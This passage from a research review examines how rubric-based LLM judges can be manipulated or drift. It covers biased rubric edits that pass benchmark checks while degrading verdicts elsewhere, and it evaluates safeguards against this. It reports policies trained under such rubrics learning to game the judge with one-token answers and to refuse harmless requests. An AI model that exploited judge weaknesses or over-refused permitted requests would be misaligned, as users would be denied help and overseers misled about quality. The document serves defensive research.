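Each claim can match only one reason, so the judge can't cover several reasons with one vague remark. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count, so it also can't gain by listing every difference it finds. When Chen and colleagues removed that limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

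The results depend on reference reasons written by language models. Qwen3.7-Max wrote those for the HelpSteer3 test, so the recall figures measure agreement with its reconstruction of what mattered to people. A judge could also learn to write good reasons that have little influence on its verdict. RightDiff's higher accuracy on RM-Bench, 76.1, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Chen and colleagues don't report training a policy with the judge that was rewarded only for its verdicts, so it isn't clear how much that judge's worse reasoning would have harmed the policy.

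### The same benchmark score, different preferences

Developers usually check a revised rubric by measuring how often the judge agrees with people on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that a rubric can pass this check and still lead to much worse verdicts elsewhere. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. Let $A_B(\mathcal{R})$ be the judge's agreement with human preferences on the benchmark under rubric $\mathcal{R}$, and $A_T(\mathcal{R})$ its agreement on the target domain, where developers will use the judge. Replacing $\mathcal{R}$ with $\mathcal{R}'$ causes drift if

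$$A_B(\mathcal{R}') \geq A_B(\mathcal{R}) - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad A_T(\mathcal{R}') < A_T(\mathcal{R}) - \tau$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau$ is the smallest drop that counts.

This kind of drift can happen even with a well-written rubric. Suppose a judge weighs completeness against brevity. On the benchmark, the better answer scores 0.8 for completeness and 0.7 for brevity, and the worse one scores 0.4 and 0.5, so the better answer wins under any weights. In the target domain, a thorough answer scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for brevity, and a terse one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With 60 per cent of the weight on completeness, the thorough answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. With equal weights, the terse answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. An edit that gives brevity slightly more weight would therefore reverse this verdict without changing any on the benchmark.

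Ding and colleagues used five datasets of human preferences to build four pairs of benchmark and target domain. The two pairs for helpfulness draw on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena. The two for harmlessness draw on PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how often a Qwen3-14B judge agreed with people under the original rubric, after ordinary refinement on the benchmark alone, and after deliberately biased edits. In each cell, the benchmark figure comes first and the target figure second:

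| Benchmark and target | Original rubric | Ordinary refinement | Biased edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8%, 61.9% | 73.8%, 60.4% | 73.2%, 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8%, 59.1% | 73.8%, 58.2% | 72.1%, 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6%, 82.6% | 72.2%, 85.0% | 70.6%, 54.7% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4%, 69.8% | 68.7%, 65.1% | 69.1%, 62.7% |

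The biased edits lowered target agreement by up to 9.5 percentage points on helpfulness and 27.9 on harmlessness. Benchmark agreement rose slightly for three pairs and fell by less than a point for the fourth. In the two worst cases, the judge agreed with people in the target domain little more often than chance. The same rubrics lowered target agreement on every pair for two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3.

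Reading the rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem, because two language models and human judges generally preferred the biased rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. A rubric can read well and still favour the wrong answers, which also weakens one piece of evidence for AMARIS. GPT-5.4 chose AMARIS's final rubrics over two alternatives 68 per cent of the time, partly because they seemed harder to exploit.

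### Drift without bad intent

Ordinary refinement is the more relevant comparison for a developer who isn't trying to introduce bias. With the Qwen judge, ordinary refinement lowered target agreement by 0.9 to 4.7 points on three of the four pairs and raised it by 2.4 points on the other. The largest drop was about two thirds of the drop from biased edits on the same pair, even though the benchmark score improved.

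The effect varied with the judge. When Ding and colleagues gave the ordinarily refined rubrics to Gemma, target agreement never changed by more than a point. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points on three pairs and rose by 8.1 on SafeRLHF-RMB. Refining a rubric on a benchmark can therefore raise or lower agreement elsewhere, and a developer can't tell which has happened from the benchmark score. These results don't suggest that accidental drift is usually severe, but each rubric came from a single refinement process. A system like AMARIS may revise its rubric hundreds of times, and nobody has shown whether small shifts add up or cancel out over such a run.

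### From the judge to the policy

Ding and colleagues then used the Qwen judge's verdicts to train policies. They compared one trained under the biased rubric with one trained under the original rubric, using DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better answers. A score of 50 per cent would mean that the policies were equally good. For Llama-3-8B, the policy trained under the biased rubric won this often:

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) |
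|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

So the judge's shift carried over to the policies. More surprisingly, the policies also got worse on the benchmark's own prompts, where the judge had seemed as accurate as before.

An agreement rate measures how often a rubric leads to errors, but not whether those errors favour one kind of answer. Suppose two rubrics each lead to 27 mistakes in 100 comparisons. If the first rubric's mistakes favour long answers about as often as short ones, they largely cancel out in training. But if nearly all of the second rubric's mistakes favour short answers, the policy learns to write short answers. In one of the study's examples, a rubric that favoured brevity produced a policy that gave one-token answers where a brief explanation would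 have been better. In another, the rubric treated not engaging as the safest response, and the policy began refusing harmless requests.

Ding and colleagues didn't train a policy under the rubrics refined in the ordinary way, so the study doesn't show how much accidental drift would affect a policy's behaviour.

### Tying revisions to the first rubric

One possible safeguard is to let a system clarify the criteria but not change what they require. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does this for medical questions. In its main example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it credit.

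Such mistakes were common. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent.

MetaRubric pauses training at intervals to revise the rubric. A language model proposes new wording for an ambiguous criterion, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts the change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on answers set aside for this purpose, and a separate review confirms that the new wording preserves the original requirement.

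The weights can change as well, so that criteria the policy often fails count for more. A criterion's weight is

$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for its level of importance and $\tau_g$ is an adjustment for its group. A cap on $\tau_g$ depends on the gaps between levels. If the four base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could more than double or fall by more than half.

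This limits drift but leaves some room for it. The system keeps more important criteria weighted above less important ones only if they share a label. The label records how a criterion changes when someone alters one fact in the prompt. With those base weights, a "should-have" criterion under one label could rise from 2 to 4 while a "must-have" under another fell from 4 to 2. Weight changes also don't have to pass the checks that apply to new wording, even though Ding and colleagues attribute the drift they found to changes in how the judge weighed criteria.

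Fan and Yoon tested whether the method improved scores but did not test whether it prevented drift. For Qwen3-4B, the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 10.56 with ordinary GRPO to 13.02 with MetaRubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.28 without revising the rubric. Freezing the rubric's original wording and weights while keeping MetaRubric's other features lowered its score by 3.17 points, which suggests that revision helped.

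Unlike in the AMARIS experiments, freezing the final rubric and training on it afresh recovered almost none of the gain, scoring 9.04 against the untrained model's 8.83. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria suited to the end of training may work poorly at the start. Each of their results comes from a single training run, so the disagreement with AMARIS may not be real. If they are right, though, a developer can't simply inspect the final rubric and train on that.

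By the end of training on HealthBench, the system had revised 45 per cent of more than 10,000 criteria, far more than people could easily review by hand. The checks on new wording would probably stop some drift. But answers set aside from the training domain serve much the same purpose as a benchmark, and Ding and colleagues' biased rubrics passed a benchmark. The review of meaning adds some protection, but it might also approve an edit that keeps every requirement and shifts only the emphasis.

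A stricter option is to exempt some criteria from revision. Shan and Shao describe OpenRS, which combines criteria adapted to each pair of answers with verifiable ones that act as guardrails. For the chest-pain question, a developer could fix the requirement to advise calling an ambulance and let the system revise the rest. The fixed criterion's influence could still shrink if the system kept adding others to a weighted sum. AMARIS uses its memory instead of fixed criteria. Wu and colleagues tested whether the memory improved scores and made edits steadier, but not how it affected preferences in an unchecked domain.

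### More benchmarks and more judges

Ding and colleagues did test three safeguards against drift itself. They put correctly judged examples in the judge's prompt, took a majority vote of three judges, or required the rubric to maintain its agreement on a second benchmark. The table gives the remaining drop in target agreement after biased edits, in percentage points:

| Safeguard | Ultra-Real | Ultra-Creative | SafeRLHF-RMB | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
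|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 9.0 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| Three judges | 5.8 | 4.1 | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| Second benchmark | 4.3 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 4.8 |

The examples made little difference. Voting helped noticeably on Ultra-Real but not much elsewhere, probably because all three judges followed the same rubric. Voting can remove mistakes that judges make independently, but not a preference they all get from the rubric.

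A second benchmark worked best on three pairs, cutting the drop by between a third and just over half. On SafeRLHF-RMB, where the drop was largest, it made no difference. This makes sense if a benchmark helps only when it includes the kind of conflict that the edit affects. If the better answers on both benchmarks are also the more cautious ones, neither will show that the judge has started to prefer answers that refuse harmless requests.

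People could instead label some comparisons from the target domain. If the developer tests each rubric on a separate sample, about 40 comparisons per rubric would reveal a drop from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent about four times in five. Detecting the largest accidental drop with the Qwen judge, from 69.8 to 65.1 per cent, would take around 1,500 per rubric, or fewer if the developer tests both rubrics on the same comparisons. A small check after every revision could catch the worst drift, but it would miss most of the shifts that ordinary refinement produced.
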